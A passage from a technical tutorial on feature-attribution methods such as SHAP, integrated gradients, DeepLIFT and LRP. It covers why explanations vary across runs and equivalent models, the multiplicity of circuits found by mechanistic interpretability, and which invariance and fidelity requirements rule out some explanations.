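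*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant whom a model rejects with high confidence. In one run of SHAP, the three most important features are the credit amount, the existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run with the same model and applicant, they are her savings, her checking account and her credit history. An applicant who wants to improve her chances would get completely different advice from the two lists.

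To measure how common this is, Hwang and colleagues used four datasets on credit, income and diabetes, with between 392 and 45,960 rows, and five types of model, from decision trees to neural networks. They ran SHAP five times for each case with 100 background rows, which gives ten pairs of explanations. They then counted the pairs whose top-three lists differed by more than a reference level, which they derived from rankings with a set amount of random shuffling. The FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, had the highest shares of such pairs: 24 per cent on the income data, 28 and 30 per cent on two small datasets, and 49 per cent on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed in 42.9 per cent of the pairs. On the two small datasets, the usual top feature kept its place in about 96 to 97 per cent of the runs.

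A more common measure of stability, the distance between the two lists of numbers, detected almost none of this instability. The share of pairs above its reference level rounded to 0 per cent. Many features had attributions of similar size, so a small change in the numbers could reorder them. Whether the instability matters therefore depends on how people use the explanation. It matters a good deal if a lender gives customers the top three reasons.

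Hwang and colleagues tried to reduce this variation by replacing the random rows with a few typical cases. They used K-means to group the data into clusters and took the cluster centres as the background. The explanations then varied much less between runs. But on Give Me Some Credit, the top-three lists differed from those computed with all the training data by more than the reference level in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons. For the decision tree the figure was 89 per cent, against 6 per cent for random rows. Changing the background changes how the Shapley values are defined, so K-means gave stable estimates of a slightly different quantity.

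Random variation of this sort is the easiest kind of multiplicity to reduce, because more computation helps. Yuan and colleagues, whom Hwang and colleagues cite, got more stable values when they increased the background from 100 to 1,000 rows. The election example would still have three explanations however much computation was used.

### Equally good models

Training also involves random choices, such as a network's initial weights and the order of the examples, so many different models can perform about equally well on the same task. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

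Suppose the bird patch and the feeder patch are equally bright in every training photograph for the toy hummingbird detector. The formulas $x_1 + 3x_2 - 2$ and $3x_1 + x_2 - 2$ then give the same logit for each photograph, so the training data give no basis for choosing between them. If both patches have a brightness of 0.8, both logits are 1.2. With a black reference, the first detector's attributions are 0.8 for the bird and 2.4 for the feeder, while the second detector's are 2.4 for the bird and 0.8 for the feeder. Each set of attributions is correct for its own detector. The logits differ only for photographs unlike the training ones, in which one patch is brighter than the other. For a photograph with a bright feeder and no bird ($x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$), the first detector gives a logit of 1 and the label "hummingbird", while the second gives −1 and the label "no hummingbird".

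Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a theorem about rankings of features in such cases. It concerns a feature's overall importance to a model, such as its average absolute Shapley value over many inputs, and not its part in one prediction. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
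- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model in the class.
- A ranking is complete if it decides the order of every pair of features. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the earlier sense, that attributions add up to the change in score.)

The theorem assumes that the data contain a group of correlated features and that, for any two of them, the model class includes one model that gives more importance to the first and another that gives more to the second. Under these assumptions, no ranking can have all three properties.

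The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a credit model that uses annual income and the debt-to-income ratio is trained twice, and income is more important in the first model while the ratio is more important in the second. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model has to put the ratio first, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

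The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that some models rank the two features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues derive this assumption for features that are interchangeable in the data, provided that the class also contains a copy of each model with the two features swapped. The copy predicts equally well, and its importances are reversed, as in the two toy detectors. Income and the debt ratio are correlated but not interchangeable, because each carries some information that the other lacks, so only experiments can show whether their order varies. Strong correlation alone does not guarantee opposite orders, although the paper's subtitle uses only the phrase "under collinearity" for the condition under which no ranking has all three properties. If one of two correlated features predicts the outcome much better than the other, every good model may rank it first.

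Unstable rankings seem to be common in practice. Caraker and colleagues found them in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. If two features are interchangeable, each should rank above the other in half of all training runs, so two runs should disagree about their order half the time. On a breast cancer dataset, the team measured disagreement 48 per cent of the time. The type of model affects how evenly importance is divided among correlated features. Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, keeps one feature from a correlated group and drops the rest. A random forest combines many separately trained decision trees, so it divides the importance almost equally.

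### Circuits inside one network

Attributions describe how the output depends on the input, and several internal computations can produce the same dependence. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to settle which explanation is right by looking inside the network. They search for circuits, parts of a network that produce a certain behaviour by themselves, and then try to work out what the neurons in them compute.

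In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether this field's standard criteria lead to a unique explanation. They used networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 across the 85 circuits.

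Méloux and colleagues also tried the opposite procedure, which starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". For two candidate algorithms, they searched for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each possible match by changing the value of a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change to the neurons, and checking whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

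Two circuits that differ in a single connection count separately here, so the 85 circuits are not 85 different ideas about how the network works. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because both passed a causal test that many researchers would accept as good evidence for either one alone. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the network had to learn several logic gates at once, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause.

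Language models are too large for an exhaustive search, but later studies have found related effects in them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. They got very different circuits when they resampled the prompts or changed the search settings.

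Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five language models, using common tokens (words or pieces of words) in some runs and rare ones in others. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups was enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. As a check on their tests, the researchers also trained small networks that used different components for two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

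This reassuring result may not hold when the search is varied in other ways. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a separate paper from the one on SHAP, compares circuits produced by different but defensible analysis choices and reports that they were not functionally interchangeable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. A large network has so many possible sets of connections that some very different sets must produce almost the same output. A small difference in output does not change an answer that has a clear lead over the alternatives.

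Redundancy like that in the election also occurs inside language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, including one about *The Lion King* where the first step gives the main character, "Simba", and the second gives "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with the activity they had when the model was given only the first step. This usually changed the model's preferred answer from the final one to the intermediate one. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where replacing all 12 had this effect, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer in 3 out of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 out of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 out of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such alternatives were more common when the model's original answer had only a small lead, though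 Yavuz chose the cutoff for a small lead after looking at some of the results. The study is small, but it shows that an experiment can correctly identify a group of neurons as a cause without showing that the group is the only one.

### List them all, find what they share, or fix the format

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be harmless if each lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable as long as the explanations agree about the cases that matter. The two toy detectors give the same output for every training photograph but different outputs for a feeder without a bird, which is a case a developer would want to know about.

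The simplest response is to report every explanation. This is practical for the sufficient parts of a photograph, since 90 per cent of the photographs in Chockler and colleagues' experiment had only two or three, and it revealed the tennis player's shorts. When there are too many explanations to list, as with the 45,543 interpretations of a tiny network, a developer can at least report how much they vary. For SHAP, Hwang and colleagues recommend running it several times and measuring how often the top features change. This can be slow. A single run over 9,000 borrowers took them about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days.

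Reporting only what the explanations share works well for some kinds of multiplicity. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the connections that appear in most of the repeated searches, and the shared core they found is good evidence for this approach on the tasks they studied. For rankings, Caraker and colleagues average each feature's importance over many training runs, so that interchangeable features tie. About 25 models are enough to bring the rate of reversals below 1 per cent. In the toy example, the average attribution is 1.6 for each patch, which fairly summarises what training on those photographs tends to produce but is wrong for both detectors. Someone refused a loan needs an explanation of the model that refused them, and an average over models the bank never used is a poor substitute.

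When the evidence is redundant, looking for a part common to all the explanations would give the user a blank, because the sets {A}, {B} and {C} share no member and neither do the separate sufficient parts of a photograph. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which calls this situation overdetermination, recommends querying the model in richer ways, usually with more targeted interventions. In the election, one could remove the votes singly, in pairs and all together. This would show that the candidate wins as long as at least one vote remains, a single rule that accounts for all three explanations. For a photograph, one could similarly state that any one of the marked parts is enough for the label, which seems more useful than showing either a single part or their overlap.

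A third approach is to build the form of the explanation into the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They labelled its training text with a library of more than 33,000 concepts and added a component that writes the logit of each possible output token $y$ as a sum,

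$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts leave unexplained. The model also learned to fill in masked tokens, so a mask is a normal input for it and can stand for a missing token. Madsen and colleagues argue that this deals with the Rashomon problem because the concepts, the mask and the additive formula are the same in every training run, even though the weights differ.

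With this approach, developers no longer have to choose a reference input after training, and users can compare explanations from different runs concept by concept. The loss in performance looks acceptable, since Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

But a fixed format does not guarantee the same explanation each time. The two toy detectors have the same features, black reference and additive form, yet their attributions are reversed. Two training runs of a language model could likewise divide a prediction differently among related concepts. Redundant evidence also remains a problem. Steerling-8B's attribution for an input token is the change in the logit when a mask replaces that token alone. The same test in the election would remove one vote at a time. The candidate would still win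 each time, so all three votes would get an attribution of 0.

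## Which explanations do invariance requirements rule out?

We can rule out some explanations without knowing the correct one. If a change doesn't affect what we are explaining, it shouldn't affect the explanation. A tester can make such a change and compare the explanations from before and after. If they differ, the explainer has responded to something irrelevant.

Researchers have applied this argument to four kinds of change: rebuilding the network so that it computes the same function in another way, re-encoding the inputs, adding the same amount to every logit, and moving or rearranging the input in a way that doesn't change the model's output. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on whether the change affects what the user asked about.

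### Two networks that compute the same function

Implementation invariance requires an explainer to give identical attributions for any two networks that have the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed it partly because the definition of an attribution does not refer to the inside of the network. They also reasoned that a network often has more weights than it needs to represent a function, so two training runs can arrive at different weights for the same function, and attributions should not depend on which weights result. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) builds the requirement into its definition of an attribution method, which takes only the input, the reference input and the function.

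Explainers that only run the model and record its outputs satisfy the requirement automatically, as *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) points out. Shapley values, LIME and minimal sufficient subsets are all of this kind. The gradient satisfies it too, although software computes it layer by layer. If $h$ is some intermediate quantity in the network, the chain rule says that

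$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h} \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial x},$$

and the product is the same whatever intermediate steps the network uses. Gradient times input and integrated gradients inherit this property.

DeepLIFT does not have it. This explainer runs the network on both the input and the reference input, and replaces the slope of each neuron with a discrete slope, the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in what goes into it. The aim was to avoid the misleading zero gradients of flat regions. Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample with two small networks,

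$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$
$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0. The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, and then both networks output 0. So $f$ and $g$ are the same function.

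Both networks output 1 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for the reference (0, 0). Along the straight line from the reference to the input, the output stays at 0 for the first half and then rises, with a slope of 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. Integrated gradients therefore give 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both networks.

DeepLIFT gives the same values for $f$. The input to the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by 1, so the discrete slope is ½. Since $x_1$ raised that input by 3 and $x_2$ lowered it by 1, $x_1$ gets 3 × ½ = 1.5 and $x_2$ gets −1 × ½ = −0.5. But in $g$, $x_1$ first passes through its own ReLU, whose input rises by 3 and output by 2. The discrete slope is ⅔ at that ReLU and 1 at the outer one, so $x_1$ gets 3 × ⅔ = 2 and $x_2$ gets −1.

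In both networks, a flat stretch removes part of the effect of the rise in $x_1$. In $f$ the flat stretch comes after the network has combined the two features, so DeepLIFT assigns the reduction to both of them. In $g$ it comes before, so DeepLIFT assigns the whole reduction to $x_1$. Multiplying discrete slopes along a chain of single numbers gives the correct overall slope, because the intermediate terms cancel, but this no longer works once a neuron combines several inputs.

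Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network, gives the same two conflicting answers if its rule assigns no credit to the constant −1. If the rule lets the constant keep some credit, LRP reduces to gradient times input on these networks and gives 3 and −1 for both networks. Guided backpropagation, which works like the gradient but discards negative signals at each ReLU on the way back, can also give different answers for the same function. At $x = 1$, it gives −1 for $-x$ but 0 for the equivalent $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$.

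A partial remedy, recommended by *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022), is to rewrite a network in a standard form before applying LRP, for instance by merging a step that rescales the activity with the layer next to it. This removes differences that come from splitting one linear operation into several. It would not help with $f$ and $g$, which have no linear steps to merge.

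Implementation invariance is still a common requirement, and *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) proves that its explanations satisfy it. But it is the wrong requirement for someone who wants to know how a network computes its output. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the steps it follows, and the machinery that carries them out, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies these levels to neural networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that a system implements a computation only if its causal structure mirrors that of the computation, so matching outputs are not enough. The researchers who searched small XOR networks for circuits wanted to know which steps each network used, and an explanation that had to be the same for every XOR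 network could not show this.

A defender of DeepLIFT could use this argument, since the 2 for $x_1$ in $g$ does reflect where the flat stretch is. But a user who receives only the numbers 2 and −1 cannot infer this, and will read them as contributions to the output. Implementation invariance therefore seems a fair requirement for attributions that developers present this way.

### The same image in a different encoding

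Different numbers can also represent the same photograph. Some software stores black as 0 and white as 1, and other software stores black as −1 and white as 0. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) proposed input invariance, the requirement that an explanation not depend on such choices if the model compensates for them.

Suppose a linear model takes two pixels as input, with weights (2, 1) and a constant term, or bias, of 0. An image with a white pixel followed by a black one is (1, 0), and the output is 2. Subtracting 1 from every pixel value turns this image into (0, −1). Setting the bias to 3 restores the original output for every image. For this one, 2 × 0 + 1 × (−1) + 3 = 2. In general, if a model has weights $w$ and bias $b$, and the shift adds a vector $m$ to each input, the new bias is $b - w \cdot m$.

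The gradient is (2, 1) in both encodings. Gradient times input changes from (2, 0) to (0, −1), so the white pixel no longer gets any credit and the black pixel, which had none, now counts against the prediction. Integrated gradients change in the same way if the reference is all zeros, but stay at (2, 0) if the reference is a black image. Black is (0, 0) in the old encoding and (−1, −1) in the new one, so the image differs from it by (1, 0) in both.

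Kindermans and colleagues ran the same test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons on images with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for values from −1 to 0 by changing only the biases in the first layer. Both networks were 98.3 per cent accurate and gave matching outputs for every digit.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation produced identical heatmaps for the two networks, but gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a zero reference did not. Integrated gradients with a black reference also produced identical heatmaps, as did PatternAttribution, a relative of LRP that derives its reference from how the data vary. SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps for many noisy copies of an image, produced identical heatmaps if and only if the method it averaged did.

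The black reference passed only because the shift was the same for every pixel. When the team added a checkerboard pattern to all the images and adjusted the biases to match, the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps of integrated gradients with either reference. They also computed a shift from a hand-drawn cat, limited to 0.3 in each direction so that the digit stayed visible. The heatmaps meant to explain the digit's classification then showed a cat. Of the attribution methods in the test, only PatternAttribution was unaffected, because adding a fixed pattern to every image does not change how the pixels vary together.

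The two-pixel example suggests that these heatmaps look wrong because nobody noticed that the shift had changed the question they answer. In the new encoding, an all-zero reference is a white image. A white image has an output of 3 and ours has an output of 2, and the whole difference comes from our second pixel being black. So (0, −1) correctly explains why our image gets its score rather than the score of a white image.

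If the reference input is part of the question, a tester who re-encodes the input should re-encode the reference as well. Sundararajan and Najmi include this in their version of the requirement, affine scale invariance, which covers both shifts and changes of unit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy it. Even the checkerboard is harmless under this rule, because the re-encoded black image also contains it, so subtracting that reference from the re-encoded input removes the pattern. The MNIST experiment is therefore strong evidence against choosing a reference by its numbers, such as "zero everywhere", without checking what they represent, but weaker evidence against integrated gradients as a method.

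The plain gradient changes when the unit of an input changes. Suppose a model's score is 0.1 times the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and the temperature is 50 °F, or 10 °C. The gradient is 0.1 per degree Fahrenheit and 0.18 per degree Celsius. Gradient times input gives 5 in Fahrenheit and 1.8 in Celsius, because the two scales have different zeros. Integrated gradients with the freezing point as the reference give 1.8 on both scales.

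Requiring invariance to non-linear re-encodings also rules out integrated gradients. In the earlier example of $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gave each feature ½. If a database stores the square of the first feature, $u = x_1^2$, the function becomes $\sqrt{u}\,x_2$, and integrated gradients give ⅓ to the first feature and ⅔ to the second. The endpoints are the same, but integrated gradients follow a straight line between them, and a straight line in the new encoding is a curve in the old one. Shapley values use only combinations of the input's values and the reference's values, so they stay at ½ each. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) proves a similar result for a feature's importance across a whole population. This is an advantage of Shapley values for tabular data, where the choice between recording income and recording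 its logarithm is often arbitrary.

Any attribution to single features changes when the features are re-encoded in a way that mixes them. Suppose a lender's model adds the number of slightly late payments to twice the number of very late ones. A customer with one of each scores 3, with 1 attributed to the slightly late count and 2 to the very late count. If the lender instead records the total number of late payments and the number of very late ones, the same model adds those two numbers, and the attributions become 2 for the total and 1 for the very late count. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) discusses such overdue payments and proposes Shapley values for whole groups of features. As a group, the two features get an attribution of 3 in both encodings.

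In practice, developers often re-encode data in ways that lose information. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a model fixed and replaced people's ages with a typical age for their age band. For one person in a US census dataset, using 12 equal bands moved age from the most important feature to the fifth. In some cases age moved by up to 20 places. Merging racial categories could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. Hwang and colleagues warn that a company could use such steps to hide discrimination from an auditor.

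These cases do not necessarily show that SHAP made a mistake. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, repeated the experiment with a random forest that predicts income, and proved that SHAP's output is exactly what it would be if someone changed the age given to the original model and changed the ages in the background data to match. With three bands of equal width, every age under 41.3 is replaced by 29.2. A 41-year-old's attribution should change when the model receives the age of a 29-year-old. Input invariance applies only when the model's output stays the same for every input, and here the output may change.

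Patel also measured how much attributions vary when the explainer is rerun. For 120 people and six ways of banding age, SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than it did between reruns in all six. LIME's did so in only two, but LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between reruns, so noise may have hidden a real effect. The ranking of features barely changed, and the top three were usually the same. These effects were much milder than those reported by Hwang and colleagues, who used different data and highlighted the largest changes.

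### The same amount added to every logit

Suppose a classifier with two classes has the logits $(x_1,\, 0)$, and another has the logits $(x_1 + 5x_2,\, 5x_2)$. The second classifier adds $5x_2$ to both logits. The softmax formula cancels any such addition $g$, because

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{S_k}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} .$$

The two classifiers therefore give identical probabilities for every input, but the gradient of the first logit is (1, 0) for one and (1, 5) for the other. Judging by these gradients, $x_2$ is irrelevant to one classifier and the most important feature of the other, although neither classifier's probabilities depend on it.

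Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) observe in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that $g$ can be any function of the input. Someone could therefore give a classifier's logit gradients almost any pattern without changing any of its predictions. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes such a change to VGG19. Heatmaps based on the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image whatever the class, while heatmaps based on its probabilities stayed the same.

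How serious this is depends on what counts as the classifier's output. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes two views. If the logits are the real output and the probabilities only a convenient way to display them, the two classifiers above compute different functions and should get different explanations. If the probabilities are the output, the classifiers are the same function, and explaining a single logit violates implementation invariance. The second view seems better for ordinary classifiers. Training usually scores a network only on its probabilities, so the part that all the logits share is largely a by-product of training.

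Explaining the probability instead has two drawbacks. The probability also depends on the other classes' scores, which is why Simonyan and colleagues objected to it. Its gradient is also close to zero when the network is very confident, so noise can dominate the heatmap. It is better to explain the difference between two logits, which addresses questions like "why husky and not shih-tzu?". Anything added to both logits cancels, and in the example the difference is $x_1$ for both classifiers. Shared additions were never a problem for the toy hummingbird detector, because its logit for "no hummingbird" is always 0. With a thousand classes and no particular alternative in mind, one can subtract the average of all the logits.

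*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that, in practice, researchers seldom distinguish clearly between logits and probabilities. In its tests, methods related to integrated gradients did better with logits, and methods related to Grad-CAM did better with probabilities.

Logit gradients often highlight sensible parts of an image, which is puzzling if they could look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class. Its gradient would then indicate which changes would make the picture a more typical husky, and these changes need not involve the features that separate huskies from other dogs.

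To test the idea, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with extra terms that made this implicit measure of typicality either more accurate or less accurate. They then removed the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant. Accuracy fell least for the networks with the better measure and most for the network with the worse one. The improved networks' gradients even identified the pixels an ordinary network could do without better than that network's own gradients did.

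This fits the hypothesis, but a simpler training term that only discouraged steep gradients worked about as well, so the benefit may come from less noisy gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for explanation at all. The algebra supports a narrower conclusion, that one should not explain a single logit when the question is about the classifier's probabilities or its choice of label.

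### Shifts, rotations and reorderings

In the changes so far, the tester altered the model. A tester can also leave the model alone and transform the input. Take a network that looks for abnormal heartbeats in an electrocardiogram and gives the same output wherever in the recording the beat starts. Its output is invariant under shifts in time. A heatmap of the recording should not stay the same, however. If the abnormal beat moves two seconds to the right, the highlighted region should move two seconds to the right as well. This property is equivariance. For a model $f$, an attribution $e$ and a transformation $T$,

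$$f(Tx) = f(x) \quad \text{should imply} \quad e(Tx) = T\,e(x).$$

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turned this into a score. They take a group $G$ of transformations, meaning a set whose members one can combine and undo, and average the similarity between the two sides:

$$\mathrm{Equiv}_G(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{T \in G} \mathrm{sim}\big(e(Tx),\, T\,e(x)\big).$$

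For attributions, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, so a perfect method scores 1.

The researchers chose five models that were exactly invariant by design. One classified electrocardiograms and another classified pictures of clothing, and neither model's output changed when the input was shifted with wraparound at the edges. The outputs of the other three did not depend on the order in which the data listed the atoms of a molecule, the points of a three-dimensional shape, or the words of a film review. For molecules and shapes, there are far too many possible orders to check, so they sampled 50 for each example.

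Attribution methods with a fixed, symmetrical reference scored well on equivariance. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that gradient-based methods, and those that replace features, are equivariant if the transformations only rearrange the features and leave the reference unchanged. A black image meets this condition because it stays black when shifted. Two methods that use random references, Gradient SHAP and feature permutation, did not reach a perfect score. In one case, the network gave a T-shirt exactly the same probability before and after a shift, but Gradient SHAP produced a visibly different map.

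Some explanations should be invariant rather than equivariant. When the heartbeat moves, the list of training examples that most influenced a prediction should stay the same, and so should the list of human concepts that the network detects. Methods that calculate the influence of training examples from the model's loss passed this test every time. Methods that use the activity of an inner layer passed only if that layer was itself invariant.

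For explanations that fail, Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest averaging over the transformed versions of the input,

$$e_{\mathrm{inv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{T \in G} e(Tx),$$

which is perfectly invariant once the average includes the whole group. A heatmap needs an extra step, because one has to move each map back to its original position before averaging. Without that step, averaging over every possible shift turns a perfectly equivariant heatmap into a uniform grey.

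The results were much worse for models that were only nearly invariant. Networks trained on shifted images to ignore shifts had almost constant outputs, but their gradients were no longer equivariant. Srinivas and Fleuret give an example of how this can happen. Adding $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to a function changes its value by at most $\epsilon$, but can change its slope by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the output changes by at most 0.001 and the slope by up to 10. The gradient is still correct, because the model's slope really does change. So a low score on a nearly invariant model may be due to unevenness in the model rather than a fault in the explainer.

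Ordinary photographs raise this difficulty all the time. Tětková and Hansen, in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, changed the brightness, hue and saturation of ImageNet photographs, and also rotated, scaled and shifted them. They divided the stability of each explainer's heatmaps by the stability of the network's predicted probability, so that 1 means the explanation was as stable as the prediction. These are some of their scores for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier:

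| Explainer | Brightness | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.468 | 0.127 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.478 | 0.209 |
| LRP (most stable version) | 0.923 | 0.796 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.005 | 0.819 |

These results are nearly the reverse of those for implementation invariance. The gradient and integrated gradients pass that test, while guided backpropagation and most versions of LRP fail it. Training the network on more varied images made almost no difference to the scores.

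Guided backpropagation's high score is not a reason to prefer it. When Tětková and Hansen blacked out the pixels that each explainer ranked highest, the predicted probability fell much less for guided backpropagation than for LRP. They cite Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation depends little on the network and partly reconstructs the image. If a method mostly reconstructs the image, its explanation will naturally rotate with the image.

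### A map that passes every test

An explainer that assigns 1 to every pixel, for every model and every image, satisfies all the requirements above, even though it ignores the model and so explains nothing. Its output does not change when someone rebuilds the network, re-encodes the input or adds a function to the logits. It is also equivariant, because a uniform map stays uniform when shifted or rotated.

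Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, make this point about a related measure, the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. The explanation with the best possible score is a constant one, which they call "vacuous". They therefore add a second measure, infidelity, which checks whether the attributions $\phi$ predict what happens to the output when a change $I$ is subtracted from the input:

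$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

In the toy hummingbird photograph, blackening the feeder patch lowers its brightness by 0.8 and the logit by 2.4. The uniform map predicts that the logit will fall by 0.8, while the gradient, which is 3 for the feeder, correctly predicts 2.4. Infidelity therefore excludes the uniform map, but it doesn't pick out a single explainer, because someone still has to decide which changes matter and the optimal explainer depends on that choice. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient is optimal if $I$ is a tiny change to one feature, and that Shapley values (after division by the feature values) are optimal for a certain way of removing random sets of features.

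Another approach is to require that the explanation change when the prediction does. *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) measures how heatmaps respond when an image is altered. Consistency is how similar the heatmaps are when the predicted label stays the same, and sensitivity is how different they are when it changes. The paper also compares the finished network with earlier stages of its training. The COSE score is the harmonic mean of the two measures, so a method that always produces the same uniform map scores 0 because its sensitivity is 0.

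Across five datasets and eight types of trained model, Grad-CAM had the highest average score of seven methods, at 64.66 per cent, with integrated gradients at 61.33. But on photographs of 200 bird species with a ResNet50 network, Grad-CAM scored 44.01 per cent and integrated gradients 60.05. Grad-CAM highlights large regions, and two similar species may differ only in a small detail within the same region.

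Sensitivity in this sense can penalise a correct explanation. The toy detector's gradient is (1, 3) whether the label is "hummingbird" or "no hummingbird", so a gradient map that changed with the label would be wrong. Likewise, a network may use the same beak to tell a flamingo from an ibis, in which case the heatmap should highlight the beak for both labels. A safer requirement is that an explanation change when the fact it describes changes, which means first stating what that fact is.

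The table compares the main explainers on three of the requirements. It assumes exact calculations, and the last column also assumes an exactly invariant model and transformations that only rearrange features. The table omits additions to the logits because the result there depends on which output is explained, not on the explainer. Every method in the table except the uniform map can fail if it explains a single logit, but a method that satisfies implementation invariance need not fail if it explains a difference between logits.

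| Explainer | Same function, different network | Re-encoded inputs | Symmetries of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | Passes for shifts, fails for changes of unit | Passes |
| Gradient times input | Passes | Fails for shifts, passes for changes of unit | Passes |
| Integrated gradients | Passes | Passes for shifts and units if the reference is re-encoded too, fails for non-linear changes | Passes if the reference is symmetrical |
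| Shapley values with a reference input | Passes | Passes for any reversible change to single features if the reference is re-encoded too | Passes if the reference is symmetrical |
| LIME | Passes | Depends on how it alters the input | Depends on how it alters the input |
| DeepLIFT | Fails | Passes for shifts and units if the reference is re-encoded too | Passes only if the layers and the reference are symmetrical |
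| LRP | Fails, except under rules that reduce it to gradient times input | Fails for shifts with the usual zero reference | Passes only if the layers are symmetrical |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails | Passes for shifts, fails for changes of unit | Passes only if the layers are symmetrical |
| Uniform map | Passes | Passes | Passes |

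## What does an attribution tell a user about the model's behaviour?

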